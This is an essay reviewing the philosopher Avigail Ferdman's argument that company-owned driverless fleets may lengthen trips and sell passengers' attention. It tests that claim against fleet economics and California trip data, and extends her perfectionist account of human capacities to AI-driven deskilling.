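# Avigail Ferdman on corporate ownership of automated vehicles and who should govern automation

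## The article and the ideas it rests on

In the article *Corporate ownership of automated vehicles* (2020), the philosopher Avigail Ferdman argues that a company that owns a fleet of driverless cars and sells rides in them may profit from keeping passengers on the road longer and from selling their attention during the ride. This would worsen traffic, harm passengers' well-being, and create a new gap between people who can pay to escape personalised targeting and those who cannot.

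The article takes up nineteen pages of the first 2020 issue of the journal *Transport Reviews*. Only subscribers can read the full text, so this account is based on the public abstract and notes.

Ferdman heads the Technology Ethics Lab in the Department of Humanities and Arts at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa. She also co-leads a programme there that brings ethical questions into science and engineering courses. The Neaman Institute, a policy research body, lists her as a fellow whose main subject is artificial intelligence and human flourishing. Her early publications on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, are in political philosophy and include papers on public space and on public goods such as national parks and the humanities. The recent ones are mostly about AI, particularly whether it weakens human abilities and whether it should have a part in political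 decisions. The transport article dates from the shift between these subjects and draws on both. Ferdman starts with a question about who owns a service and answers it partly with a theory of the good life.

### Driverless cars and their owners

Stocker and Shaheen (2017), in *Shared Automated Vehicles*, define automated vehicles broadly, as vehicles with some level of automation that assists or replaces human control. This definition already covers airport people movers. Ferdman's argument concerns only cars that need no human driver, so that everyone on board is a passenger. She explains in a note that she writes "automated", rather than "autonomous" or "self-driving" as the press prefers, to match the standards of SAE International, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 5, the vehicle can do all the driving in any environment.

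Today's driverless cars fall short of Level 5 because they work without a driver only in certain areas and conditions. Even so, *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, as "ubiquitous" in parts of some cities. It recounts one author's recent ride in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room, with more Waymos ahead and behind. The gap between these cars and Level 5 matters little to Ferdman's argument, because in both cases the passenger has no driving to do.

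The difference between automation and autonomy is a good reason to keep to the word "automated". *Automation of the Driving Task* (Cohen and Cavoli, 2017), a discussion paper for the International Transport Forum, defines automation as the share of the driving that the vehicle carries out, and autonomy as the extent to which it chooses its own course instead of following outside instructions. Its example is a lorry in a platoon, which needs no driver but whose movements depend almost entirely on the lorry in front. A fleet car could be in much the same position, since the company's dispatch system can decide where it goes even though nobody on board steers it.

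The other technical term in Ferdman's title, "negative externality", comes from economics. It means a harm that an activity does to people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. Traffic is the textbook example, because each driver who joins a full road slows down everyone behind without paying for the delay.

Cars with the same technology can have different kinds of owners. For example, a commuter might live at the edge of a city and work in the centre, twelve kilometres away.

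Under household ownership she has bought the car. It takes the route she prefers while she reads or sleeps, and then it parks, or drives home empty for someone else in the family. She pays for the energy and the wear, so a detour costs her money and earns nobody a fare. Cohen and Cavoli call this the "business-as-usual" scenario and find that conventional carmakers support it. (A carmaker that controlled the software and the screen could still try to sell her attention, so household ownership is no complete protection.)

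Under corporate ownership, a passenger orders a ride on her phone. The company's software picks the car, the route and whatever plays on the screens inside. She pays by the trip or by subscription, and when she gets out, the car leaves for its next customer. Cohen and Cavoli report that companies such as Uber are expected to drive this market.

Under public ownership, a small automated shuttle takes a passenger to a station, and an automated bus or train takes her the rest of the way. A transport authority sets the routes and fares, decides whether there are advertisements, and answers to an elected government. When Cohen and Cavoli wrote, Singapore's authorities were planning to automate collective transport and fill the gaps with on-demand cars.

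Companies often own shared fleets, but a city can own one too. Cohen and Cavoli judged shared cars preferable to privately owned ones, and many of the writers they review hoped that sharing would reduce the number of cars and the land used for parking. Ferdman adds the question of what the shared car's owner stands to gain, which people hopeful about sharing can easily overlook.

Driverless cars may increase congestion whoever owns them, which makes Ferdman's prediction harder to test. Cohen and Cavoli warn that total distance driven could rise under private and shared ownership alike. They quote an estimate by Bierstedt and colleagues that easier travel, together with new riders who cannot now drive, could raise the distance driven per person by as much as 35 per cent. Non-drivers, a large pool of potential riders, make up more than 30 per cent of the US population. Shared cars could also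 draw passengers away from buses and trains, which would then cut services or raise fares and lose still more passengers. More traffic after company fleets arrive would therefore not prove Ferdman right unless the owners' incentives caused the extra travel.

### The attention economy

One of those incentives comes from outside transport, from the attention economy, which is the business of capturing people's attention with digital content and selling it, mostly to advertisers. In *Bowling alone in the autonomous vehicle*, a later paper on what passengers do during the ride, Ferdman (2022) describes how the longer users stay on a platform, the more attention the company can sell and the more it learns about their behaviour. The company can then aim advertisements at particular people, which can bring in more purchases than untargeted advertising. She cites a 2021 report in the *Wall Street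 Journal* that Google, Facebook and Amazon together collected more than half of all advertising spending in the United States.

In the 2020 article, Ferdman connects this business to the car. She expects corporate owners to earn revenue from personalised content and in-car entertainment as well as from fares. In a note, she offers Alphabet as a hypothetical model because it owned Google, Waymo and Sidewalk Labs. Sidewalk Labs was then planning a "smart" district in Toronto, a project it abandoned in 2020. The example shows that one company can own both an advertising business and a driverless fleet, but it is not evidence that Waymo lengthens trips or sells its passengers' attention.

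### Perfectionism and the human capacities

Ferdman's claim about well-being depends on perfectionism, a philosophical theory of what makes a life go well. Perfectionists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and difficult achievement, are good for people in themselves, whether or not people want or enjoy them. Despite its name, the theory has nothing to do with getting every detail right (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx all belong to the tradition.

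The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) divides perfectionism into two versions. Objective-goods perfectionists list good things without appealing to human nature. Human-nature perfectionists hold that these things are good because they develop capacities central to being human. Ferdman works mainly in the second version, drawing on the philosophers Thomas Hurka, Richard Kraut and Gwen Bradford.

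Ferdman gave her fullest list of the capacities in *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* (2023), three years after the transport article. They are the capacities to know, to create, to be sociable, to use the body and to exercise the will. Knowing covers perceiving, remembering, inferring and planning. Creating means producing something original and valuable through one's own agency. The social capacities include friendship, which takes patience and empathy, and moral understanding, which involves telling right from wrong in particular circumstances. The physical capacities amount to having a body in reasonable working health. The will is the capacity to make an effort against difficulty, and Ferdman calls it the most important because nobody gets good at the others without effort.

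Ferdman takes from Bradford a three-step chain in which a person uses a capacity in an activity, and the activity produces something worthwhile. On this view, neither having the capacity nor getting the result is enough. In her example, a climber and a helicopter passenger both reach the summit of Mount Everest, but only the climber has achieved anything. The same applies to machines that do things for people, since a machine may deliver the result but remove the activity that gave the result much of its value.

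The theory has three well-known rivals, and a car ride can illustrate how they differ. Suppose a passenger spends forty minutes watching short videos that the fleet company's software selects for her. She wanted to watch them, and she enjoys them. A hedonist thinks a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, and so counts the ride as good for her. A desire-satisfaction theorist thinks a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and so also counts the ride as good for her, at least if she would still want the videos after thinking it over.

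The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, is closer to Ferdman's view and easier to confuse with it. Its defenders ask what people are able to do and be, and leave the choice to them. If the passenger could have read a book or talked to a friend, she had the opportunity, and they see no loss. Ferdman thinks people must exercise their capacities to flourish, so a book the passenger could have read but did not adds nothing to her flourishing. In practice the two views may differ less than this suggests. If designers make the screen so hard to ignore that the passenger cannot really settle to a book, a defender of the capability approach can also object, because the passenger has lost a real opportunity.

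Transport researchers have mostly studied subjective well-being, which depends on how travellers feel about their lives and journeys. In *Well-being and mobility*, Ferdman (2021) adds objective well-being, which is the achievement of a person's potential in knowledge, health, friendship and other areas of life. Its value does not depend on the person's attitudes or mental state. A survey showing that passengers are content would therefore not refute her claim. This also makes the claim harder to test, because a researcher would have to find out what passengers do with their time and how their abilities change over the years.

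A reader who rejects perfectionism can accept everything Ferdman predicts about the videos and still deny that any harm has occurred, unless the passengers also end up less happy or fail to get what they want. In both the 2022 and the 2023 paper, Ferdman says she is using perfectionism to examine technology, not defending it against other theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of human-nature perfectionism also need an account of human nature that identifies the right capacities and explains why using them is good. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has questioned whether anyone can supply one.

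### The predicted harms and the status of the argument

Ferdman predicts four kinds of harm. Companies may make trips longer to raise the return on their capital and get more of the passenger's time, which may worsen congestion. Travel time may become less productive. Well-being may fall, because the ride leaves passengers fewer chances to develop and exercise their capacities. And if companies sell subscriptions that switch off personalised targeting, only people who can afford them will avoid it.

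The prediction about productive time goes against one of the standard arguments for driverless cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* lists more productive use of time than drivers can manage among the potential advantages for passengers, and Cohen and Cavoli found several writers who imagined the car as a moving office. Transport researchers use the term "positive utility" for the benefits of a journey apart from reaching the destination. Ferdman replies that a company in the attention business has reason to compete with the passenger's own plans for the time, and that it will be good at doing so.

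Only some of these problems fit the strict definition of an externality. Congestion does, because it affects other road users, who had no part in the sale. The lost working time and lower well-being fall on the passenger, who bought the ride. They count as externalities only if she did not really agree to them, perhaps because she could not foresee how hard the screen would be to ignore. Unequal access to an opt-out is a problem of distribution, not an externality. The looser usage does not undermine the argument, but it affects the choice of remedy. For example, a charge on road use could deal with congestion but would not protect a passenger's attention.

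Some of the four predictions could also hold without the others. The kind of congestion Ferdman predicts requires longer trips, but distraction, reduced well-being and unequal opt-outs could all occur even if rides take the shortest route, as long as the company sells what passengers see and hear.

Ferdman is open about the limits of her evidence. She writes in her abstract that she "speculates" about potential externalities, and she reports no experiment and no data from a working fleet. She reasons from what a company would have an incentive to do. Her wording is uneven, though. She writes that congestion "may worsen" but that the attention economy "will make it difficult" to turn travel time into productive time, although neither claim rests on observation of driverless fleets. She still concludes that regulators should start to anticipate these costs. That is reasonable even on speculative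 grounds if the rules would be harder to write once the fleets were in place. In her last note, she makes one point conditional on future research establishing a connection between the design of the vehicle's interior and passengers' attention and behaviour. Researchers could look for that connection far more easily now than in 2020, because company fleets now carry paying passengers.

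## Why a fleet owner might lengthen trips

Ferdman's prediction about congestion depends on how a fleet owner makes money. Her abstract gives the reasoning in a few sentences, which come down to five steps:

1. A company that owns a driverless fleet earns money from passengers' attention as well as from fares.
2. The longer a passenger stays on board, the more attention the company can sell.
3. The company's software chooses the route.
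4. So the company has both a reason to make trips longer than necessary and the means to do it.
5. Longer trips keep more cars on the road at any moment, which slows everyone down.

The other motive Ferdman gives the owner is a higher return on capital. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, Waymo's co-chief executive has said that the equipment on one robotaxi, a driverless car that people hail for a fare, can cost as much as $100,000. An owner who has spent that much wants each car to earn for as much of the day as possible. But this is a reason to keep the car busy, not to lengthen trips, because two short rides at fixed fares usually bring in more than one slow ride over the same hour. The argument for longer trips therefore has to rest mostly on the attention motive.

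Before Ferdman, David Roberts argued in *Vox* that fleets dependent on advertising revenue would make the car industry even more hostile to denser cities, as Brasuell (2018) recounts in *One Big Reason Driverless Cars Won't Reduce Vehicle Miles Traveled*. Ferdman considers how the same incentive affects a single ride.

### One passenger or a full bus

In her 2022 paper, Ferdman adds that the attention business works best when the passenger rides alone, because the company can then fit both the content and the route to one person. Suppose the company infers from its records that a commuter wants running shoes. If she rides alone, it can show her an advertisement for shoes and take her home past the shop. On a bus, forty people with different tastes would see the same screen, and the bus could not leave its route for one of them. Ferdman thinks this could bias the transport market towards single-rider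 cars.

The comparison holds per passenger, but not necessarily per vehicle. If a targeted advertisement is worth five times as much as an untargeted one, a bus with forty passengers still earns eight times as much from its screens as a car with one. Passengers also do not need to ride alone to see targeted advertisements. Fortune (2025) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a screen for each seat in its four-passenger cabins, so it could in principle show four people four different advertisements, though passengers who share a vehicle cannot each have a personal route.

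Owners, however, also have good reason to fill the seats, because two strangers who share a car pay two fares for roughly the cost of one trip, as *Regulating Robotaxis* points out. But it is hard to find two people who want to go the same way at the same time, and Lyft mostly gave up on shared rides in 2023. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, finds that Waymo's cars in California carried about 1.4 passengers per trip. The average for American household vehicles is 1.5. Americans mostly travelled alone or in pairs long before driverless cars, so low occupancy is weak evidence of a bias that the owners created.

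### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A passenger's attention earns the company 15 cents a minute, and running the car costs 10 cents a minute. A customer waiting elsewhere would bring in 50 cents a minute after running costs. The passenger has agreed to a fixed fare, and the company can take her home by the quickest route or one that takes ten minutes longer.

If the car would otherwise stand idle, the slow route earns $1.50 from the passenger's attention and costs $1.00 to drive, so the company gains 50 cents. If another customer is waiting, the company also gives up $5.00 from that customer and loses $4.50 overall. The slow route is therefore profitable on average only if the chance that someone is waiting is below 10 per cent.

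A fare of 30 cents a minute changes the result:

| Effect of ten extra minutes | Car would be idle | A customer is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fare | +$0.50 | −$4.50 |
| Fare of 30 cents a minute | +$3.50 | −$1.50 |

With the per-minute fare, the slow route earns the company more on average unless the chance of a waiting customer is above 70 per cent. In this example, the fare gives the company a much stronger reason to take the slow route than advertising does. Taxi drivers had the same reason long before cabs had screens.

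The risk of losing customers gives the company a reason not to lengthen trips. Suppose the passenger's future rides are worth $100 in profit. If there is a 1-in-200 chance that the delay makes her switch to a rival for good, the company loses 50 cents on average, which cancels the whole gain from the idle car.

The incentive to lengthen trips also depends on the time of day. Most cars in a fleet large enough for rush hour would be idle overnight, and some would be idle at midday. *Regulating Robotaxis* predicts that a profit-maximising company will run fewer cars than it would need to serve everyone at the peak. In rush hour, then, another customer will often be waiting, and taking a slow route will lose the company money. The incentive is strongest when the roads are emptiest, which weakens the argument that longer trips would worsen congestion.

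### What a minute of attention is worth

The example assumes 15 cents a minute for attention. In *No, ads won't pay for your robotaxi ride*, Brad Templeton (2018) uses American television to estimate a much lower figure, about 1 cent a minute. An advertiser pays about $20 to show a thousand people a thirty-second spot, and an hour of television has about thirty spots, so the network earns around 60 cents per viewer per hour. Templeton puts the cost of running an ordinary car at about $20 an hour and expects robotaxis to lower it to perhaps $4 an hour in cities.

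At 1 cent of income and just under 7 cents of cost per minute, the detour in an otherwise idle car loses about 57 cents instead of gaining 50. The company would have to earn roughly seven times as much from attention to break even.

These figures are rough and date from 2018, and some may understate the incentive Ferdman describes. Print advertising earned about three times as much per hour as television, and a wealthy passenger is worth more to advertisers than an average one. Crawling along a busy street may also cost less per minute than Templeton's average, which includes costs the owner pays anyway. An owner could therefore have an incentive to lengthen trips for some passengers at some times, but on these figures the average incentive is weak.

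Templeton also doubts that passengers will look at the company's screen when they have their own phones. Alphabet might earn money from a passenger's searches on her phone, but it could earn the same from her searches at home. To profit from a longer ride, a company needs attention it would not otherwise have had.

Some in-car income would not increase with trip time. Templeton thinks restaurants and bars are likely to pay for rides to their doors. A company with such deals gets paid when the passenger arrives, so it has a reason to influence where she goes but not to take her there slowly.

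In 2022, Ferdman cited industry forecasts of a far larger business. McKinsey predicted in a 2016 report that car data would bring in $450-750 billion a year worldwide by 2030. The bank UBS forecast $2.3 trillion in US revenue from driverless vehicles by 2030, with 70 per cent of it from selling experiences to passengers.

Most of the "experience" in the UBS figure seems to be the ride itself, although the figure is easy to misread as a forecast about advertising. The Quartz article Ferdman cites gives robotaxi services as the largest part, at $1.2 trillion, and Highways Magazine gives $472 billion for advertising and services inside the car. Together these make up roughly 70 per cent of the total. The total may also be global rather than American. Autovista24's *Car-sharing companies state aims as rapid market growth predicted* (2018) reports it as a global figure of $2.8 trillion, or €2.3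 trillion, so someone may have mistaken euros for dollars.

In *~$700bn opportunity by 2030, but only for those moving fast*, UBS cut its estimate for car software and related services from about $2 trillion to about $700 billion because full automation was arriving later than it had expected. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) puts the American share of the 2035 robotaxi market at only $48 billion.

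Actual revenue is tiny by comparison. Waymo's annualized revenue was $284 million at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026, according to *Booking.com of robotaxi* by Sacra, a private research firm. *Waymo Could Hit $114 Billion In Revenue By 2030* (Chowdhry, 2018) reported that UBS had forecast $114 billion for Waymo in 2030, about 320 times the February 2026 rate.

Sacra's figures of $355 million a year and about 500,000 paid rides a week work out to nearly $14 a ride. At Templeton's rate, a twenty-minute ride would earn 20 cents from advertising. An owner would have to be very sure that passengers did not mind the delay before risking fares for more advertising revenue.

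### Riders, rivals and the owner's own traffic

Passengers would probably mind longer trips. Ferdman supports her claim about single-rider cars with a 2021 study by Bruce Schaller, who found that car users who switch to ride-hailing tend to choose solo rides for their travel time, reliability, comfort and privacy. But this finding weakens her argument about long trips, since people who ride alone partly to save time are unlikely to accept a detour. They might not notice losing a few minutes in city traffic, but they could easily spot a long detour on a phone map.

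Passengers can also go elsewhere, at least for now. *Regulating Robotaxis* puts Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco at 22 per cent in late 2025, when it was competing with Uber and Lyft. Passengers who want a driverless ride have less choice. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) reports that only Waymo could charge for driverless rides in the state that August. If robotaxis eventually displaced taxis and much public transport, the owner would have little reason to fear losing a passenger over a slow ride.

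A large fleet has another reason to avoid adding traffic, since the extra traffic delays its own cars. *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets* (Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi, 2023) presents an economic model of this effect. One company carries some of the travellers, and the rest travel independently. They use two identical routes, and each route gets slower as more people use it. Unlike an independent driver, the company takes account of the delay it causes to its own passengers, because they will pay less for a slow ride. The larger its fleet, the more of the delay from a pointless detour falls on its own cars.

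However, Boffa and colleagues also find that the company has a reason to slow some passengers down. With driverless cars, it can decide who takes which route, which is very hard to enforce with human drivers. It crowds some passengers onto one route so that it can charge others more for the clearer one. Some difference in traffic between the routes is good for travellers overall, because people whose time is worth most get to travel faster. But when everyone uses the fleet and nobody is priced out, the company makes the traffic so uneven that travellers and the company together are worse off than if both routes were equally busy.

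Delay in the model rises in proportion to traffic, so an uneven split raises the average travel time. If 100 travellers split evenly, each faces 50 units of delay, but if they split 70 to 30, the average rises to 58.

The company lengthens trips only when its fleet is large. If everyone travels, it must carry more than half of all travelers, because otherwise independent drivers move to the clearer route until both routes are equally slow. If high fares keep some people at home, driverless fleets can leave society better or worse off than conventional ones. The economists do not model competition, but they expect similar results if rival fleets share both routes.

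The model doesn't include advertising, but it gives a better-developed reason to expect some slow rides than the attention economy does. It assigns the slow route to the passengers who would pay least to avoid it, and they are not necessarily the ones advertisers most want to reach.

### Will passengers get anything done?

Before Ferdman predicted that passengers would get less done, Patrick Singleton had asked in a 2019 article in the same journal whether travellers in driverless cars would really use their time productively. The same question applies to household cars, since their owners will also have phones with them.

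Ferdman's claim holds only if corporate ownership makes things worse, and here the owner's incentives are mixed. Boffa and colleagues note that passengers who can use their time well mind delay less and will pay more for the ride, which can raise the company's profit. A company that interrupts a passenger's work for 20 cents of advertising may lose more than that in fares. It could instead sell her a quiet ride at a higher price, which resembles the subscription Ferdman expects.

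So the prediction is most plausible for passengers who would pay little for quiet but whose attention advertisers still value. It is less plausible for the commuter who wants to finish a report, whom most people have in mind when they talk about productive travel time.

### What robotaxi companies do now

Alphabet is Ferdman's model of a company that combines an advertising business with a driverless fleet. Amazon, which owns Zoox, also sells a great deal of advertising. Tesla, the other large American contender, makes its money mainly from selling cars. The companies have much of what combining the two would need, including cameras in the cabin and accounts that identify the rider.

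In April 2025, Tesla North's *Waymo May Use In-Car Camera Data for AI Training and Ads* described an unpublished page of Waymo's privacy policy, under which the company could share data "to tailor products, services, ads, and offers". Riders could opt out of having their information used for AI training. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had "no plans" to use cabin footage to train AI models for targeted advertising, according to Hawkins in *Waymo: 'no plans' to use in-car camera data for targeted ads*. The denial did not cover other rider data, such as destinations.

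Robotaxi cabins have gained more screens since then. *Waymo adds Gemini AI and new user interface to Ojai robotaxi* (Awan, 2026) describes a cabin with a three-screen interface and Google's Gemini assistant, which answers questions about the journey but is separate from the driving system. The same month, the trade publication AdExchanger (2026) wrote that advertisers were "licking their chops" at the prospect of robotaxi cabins, and discussed sponsored rides and local promotions as future developments.

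The way companies price and measure rides seems to give them a reason to keep trips quick. Ride-hailing apps usually quote a fare in advance, so a detour earns nothing extra from the passenger. *Regulating Robotaxis* predicts that robotaxi companies will charge more in rush hour, as Uber and Lyft do, which would make a car's time most valuable when traffic is worst. S&P Global (2025) reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai reached city-wide profitability in Guangzhou with an average of 23 rides a day.

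### What the trip records show

The best public evidence on actual trips comes from California, where companies must report monthly totals to the state regulator. Abdelhalim analysed about 14 million Waymo trips made between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars drove more than 86 million miles but carried a passenger for only about 54 per cent of them. For the rest, they were driving to a pick-up or moving around between requests.

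Empty driving is thus a much larger and better documented source of extra traffic than detours. It also has a different cause, because an empty car brings the owner no fare and no passenger attention, so the owner has good reason to reduce empty driving. Waymo cut its empty distance from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, although empty miles levelled off at 43 to 45 per cent of its total from mid-2025. Zoox, which is much smaller, drove 56.7 per cent of its California miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*. An estimated 40 per cent or more of conventional ride-hailing miles are also driven without a paying passenger.

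Waymo's passenger trips have become longer since mid-2025, which fits Ferdman's argument. Abdelhalim attributes this to expansion into the suburbs and the start of freeway service. That explanation is more likely, since people in spread-out areas have further to go. Distance is also a poor measure of what Ferdman predicts, because a freeway route can be longer but quicker, and a company that wanted more of a passenger's time could send the car down a slower street.

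Waymo has had the opportunity to lengthen trips. At the end of 2025, its cars in California waited about 18 minutes on average between passengers, and the company met 95.5 per cent of ride requests in that quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. At many hours, a ten-minute detour would not have kept anyone waiting for a car. Neither this spare time nor the monthly totals can show whether Waymo lengthened any trips.

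To find out whether a company was lengthening rides to sell passengers' attention, researchers would need records of individual trips. They could compare each ride with the quickest route available at the time, excluding delays for safety or for picking up another passenger. If the company were doing this, unexplained delays should be most common when its cars would otherwise be idle, and among the passengers whose attention earned it the most money.

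## Attention, control and human capacities

A company whose vehicles always took the quickest route could still affect passengers through what it showed them on the way. In her 2022 paper, Ferdman argues that whoever holds a person's attention has some control over that person, an idea she takes from Michael Goldhaber's 1997 essay on the attention economy. She supports it by citing the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, who holds that attention determines which possibilities a person takes seriously and which features of her surroundings she notices. A company that directs a passenger's attention therefore influences both.

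Suppose a passenger is riding home at six with nothing planned for dinner. The company knows from earlier rides that she likes Thai food, and the cabin screen shows her a Thai restaurant near the route with a table available. The company would be coercing her if it refused to let her out until she booked, and deceiving her if the restaurant were full, because she would be deciding based on a false belief. It does neither, since the offer is true and she can ignore it. But she is now wondering whether she wants Thai food, when she might otherwise have phoned her sister or thought about what was in the fridge.

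"Control" is a strong word for how the company directs a passenger's attention, and for most rides "influence" seems better. A friend who points out a heron by the river also directs her attention, and nobody would say that the friend controls her. Ferdman's case rests on the conditions in the cabin, where the passenger is captive in a small space full of screens and the company tailors the content to her data and makes it hard to put down. How close this comes to control varies. Someone who looks out of the window for the whole ride is under nobody's control, while someone who keeps meaning to stop watching and doesn't is much closer to being controlled.

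Ferdman's argument about well-being requires only the weaker claim that the screen displaces other things the passenger might have done.

### What the cabin leaves out

Ferdman adds to perfectionism the claim that capacities need something in a person's surroundings to trigger them, and that they weaken without exercise. Early opportunities also shape later choices, since people tend to pursue what they have already learned to do. Good surroundings are therefore rich and varied. A cabin built for one rider and paid for by advertising is neither rich nor varied, so time spent in it may lower the rider's well-being.

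To describe such surroundings, Ferdman borrows political philosopher Michael Walzer's 1986 distinction between open-minded and single-minded spaces. Planners design an open-minded space for many uses, including ones they cannot foresee, and people there tolerate or even take an interest in what others are doing. A city square with benches and market stalls would qualify. A single-minded space serves one purpose, and people usually hurry through it. Ferdman thinks the single-rider cabin is closer to a single-minded space.

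However, the distinction does not quite fit her argument, which depends on whether a place prompts people to use their capacities. A space with a single purpose can do that very well. A library reading room, for example, has one main purpose and is an excellent place to exercise the capacity to know.

Ferdman follows Thomas Hurka in holding that the best knowledge uses general principles to explain many particular facts. A cyclist might notice that the shops on one street are closing, see that the new shops are all near the station, and work out why. The cyclist also feels the hills and smells the bakery, while a car passenger sits still and gets only sights and sounds. Ferdman adds that bodily movement helps the brain form memories, but the paper she cites is about children learning geometry through movement, which is weak support for a claim about commuters.

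One objection is that a passenger might learn more from reading a good history of the city for forty minutes than from cycling through it for as long. Ferdman accepts this possibility but, as with paid work, expects passengers to turn to their screens instead. Her argument about knowledge thus depends heavily on her argument about willpower.

Walking and cycling may also be the wrong comparison. A commuter who lives twelve kilometres from work would need well over two hours to walk there. Ferdman cites research by Wang and Akar suggesting that people who now drive alone will probably keep commuting alone in automated vehicles. They already travel in a sealed cabin, and they cannot read while they drive. In an automated vehicle they would lose practice in finding their way and judging traffic, but gain free time. Whether their capacity to know suffers depends on how they use that time.

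The comparison with driving gives Ferdman's argument about sociability a little support. She argues that moral understanding grows through physical presence, because people learn to read each other's gestures, posture and gaze. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement constantly negotiate who gives way and come to trust each other to behave competently. Drivers do some of this too, for example when one waves another out of a side street, but passengers in driverless cars do none of it.

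A bus passenger staring at her phone may seem unlikely to gain much moral understanding from the ride. Ferdman does not discuss this case, but her account suggests a reply. The passenger still moves her bag for a stranger and overhears conversations she would not have chosen, though nobody knows how much moral understanding such encounters produce. The worry about losing such encounters is more serious if single-rider fleets displace public transport, since people would then share fewer places with those unlike themselves. Ferdman concedes that private cars already have this effect and claims only that automated ones might speed it up.

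The passenger could also spend the ride talking to friends online. Ferdman accepts that real friendship may be possible online, but she draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor to argue that social media is a poor place to learn patience and empathy, because users can leave any conversation that stops being fun. That seems right about scrolling through a feed, but less convincing about a long phone call with a friend who is having a bad week, and a quiet cabin is a good place for such a call.

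**Will.** People tend to overestimate their willpower, so a passenger may sincerely plan to work and end up watching videos. Ferdman thinks a cabin that exploits this weakness damages the other capacities as well, since they depend on the will.

Yet people exercise the will by facing difficulty, including the temptations in a vehicle's cabin. A passenger who finished a book despite them would have achieved more than one who read it in a silent room. Ferdman has to answer that most passengers will not finish the book. She says that good surroundings should prompt people to use the will and should limit whatever suppresses it. This answer is plausible, but it makes her argument depend on how often passengers give in to temptation, and she has no data on that.

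### The limits Ferdman sets, and one she does not

Ferdman assumes a future in which most trips carry one person. She calls this future plausible but says she is not predicting it, and she leaves shared rides aside for lack of space. She also considers only the passenger during the ride, which excludes pedestrians, cyclists and the benefits of arriving. An old man who can no longer drive, for example, might spend twenty dull minutes in the vehicle on the way to an afternoon with his grandchildren. Ferdman acknowledges gains of this kind, along with greater safety and less stress, but she does not weigh them against the losses. She therefore gives a reason to think the ride could be bad for people in one respect, but automated vehicles could still improve their lives overall.

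The losses may also be easy to make up. Two twenty-minute rides take about 4 per cent of a sixteen-hour waking day, and a passenger who arrives rested might go for a walk in the evening.

Much of this argument does not depend on who owns the vehicle. The stillness, the missing smells and the absence of strangers would be the same in a car that the passenger owned, or in a one-person pod that the city ran. Only the claims about distraction and weakness of will depend on someone selling her attention. Companies can already do that through her phone in any vehicle, so the fleet owner is to blame only for what the cabin adds.

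### Good cars and good lives

Much of Ferdman's complaint applies to ordinary cars, which raises the question of whether digital technology deserves special treatment. Wittingslow (2024) asked this in *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, a commentary on Ferdman's 2023 paper about technology and flourishing.

Ryan Wittingslow likes Ferdman's approach because it fills a gap in the philosophy of design. Philosophers in that field can explain what makes a thing good of its kind. A Tomahawk cruise missile is a good bomb if it does what its designers intended and its users can use it that way, but that doesn't settle whether using it is good at all. Wittingslow thinks Ferdman's account can help here, because its test is whether a technology helps people develop and use capacities that matter morally. A robotaxi cabin could be smooth, quiet and never boring,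 and so excellent as a cabin, but still do its passengers no good. Wittingslow sees no reason to restrict the test to digital technology, though, since older tools also open up some actions and close off others.

In her reply, *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, Ferdman (2024) concedes that there is no analytic difference but defends the distinction on moral grounds. She argues that digital systems spread very quickly, replace human activity in many areas at once, and may lead people to value their capacities less. Her example is the navigation app, which tells people where to turn when they could have gathered information and worked out the route for themselves.

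She presents this as a sketch, and it replaces a difference in kind with a difference of degree, which someone would have to measure. The conventional car is an awkward case for her because it reduced the need to walk and the chance of meeting strangers long before it contained any software. Wittingslow's broader version of the theory suits automated vehicles better because it covers the enclosed cabin as well as the screen inside it.

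### From the cabin to AI assistants

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, published in *AI & Society*, Ferdman (2025) applies the same ideas to AI in general. The central term is "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's word for an action that a person's surroundings make possible. Ferdman stresses that affordances can invite actions as well as permit them. For example, a library invites reading, and a smartphone invites swiping and scrolling.

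Ferdman then uses skill as a model to explain how people develop capacities. They learn through habituation, a slow process of practice, failure and correction. They usually learn from other people, preferably in person, because a good mentor passes on a sense of why the activity is worth doing as well as how to do it. They gain what Ferdman calls agential control, which means that they start the activity themselves and adjust it as they go, whereas someone acting from mere habit responds to a trigger.

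Ferdman calls deskilling structural because if few people practise a capacity to a high level, few will value it or be able to teach it, and a newcomer cannot make up for that by trying harder. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham.

A capacity-hostile environment gives people few invitations to develop and use their capacities. The problem is worst when the loss is systematic and lasting and the environment discourages people from compensating for it elsewhere. This gives Ferdman a better answer to the point about the evening walk than she had in 2022. A washing machine removes drudgery and frees its owner to do something more demanding. But if machines also take over the owner's writing, planning, navigation and entertainment, there may be little left to switch to. By the same reasoning,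 one dull commute in an otherwise full day is not a serious harm.

Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. She follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in saying that plans settle what a person will do and coordinate that person's actions with each other and with other people's. Sunsama, a scheduling app, gathers a user's tasks each morning, prompts the user to choose priorities, fits the tasks into a calendar, moves them when something overruns and suggests when to take a break. Assistants built on large language models can do much more, and people ask them how to find a career or make up with a friend. Ferdman fears that users will stop forming their own plans and merely follow the assistant's. When a plan fails, they can blame the assistant and learn nothing from the failure.

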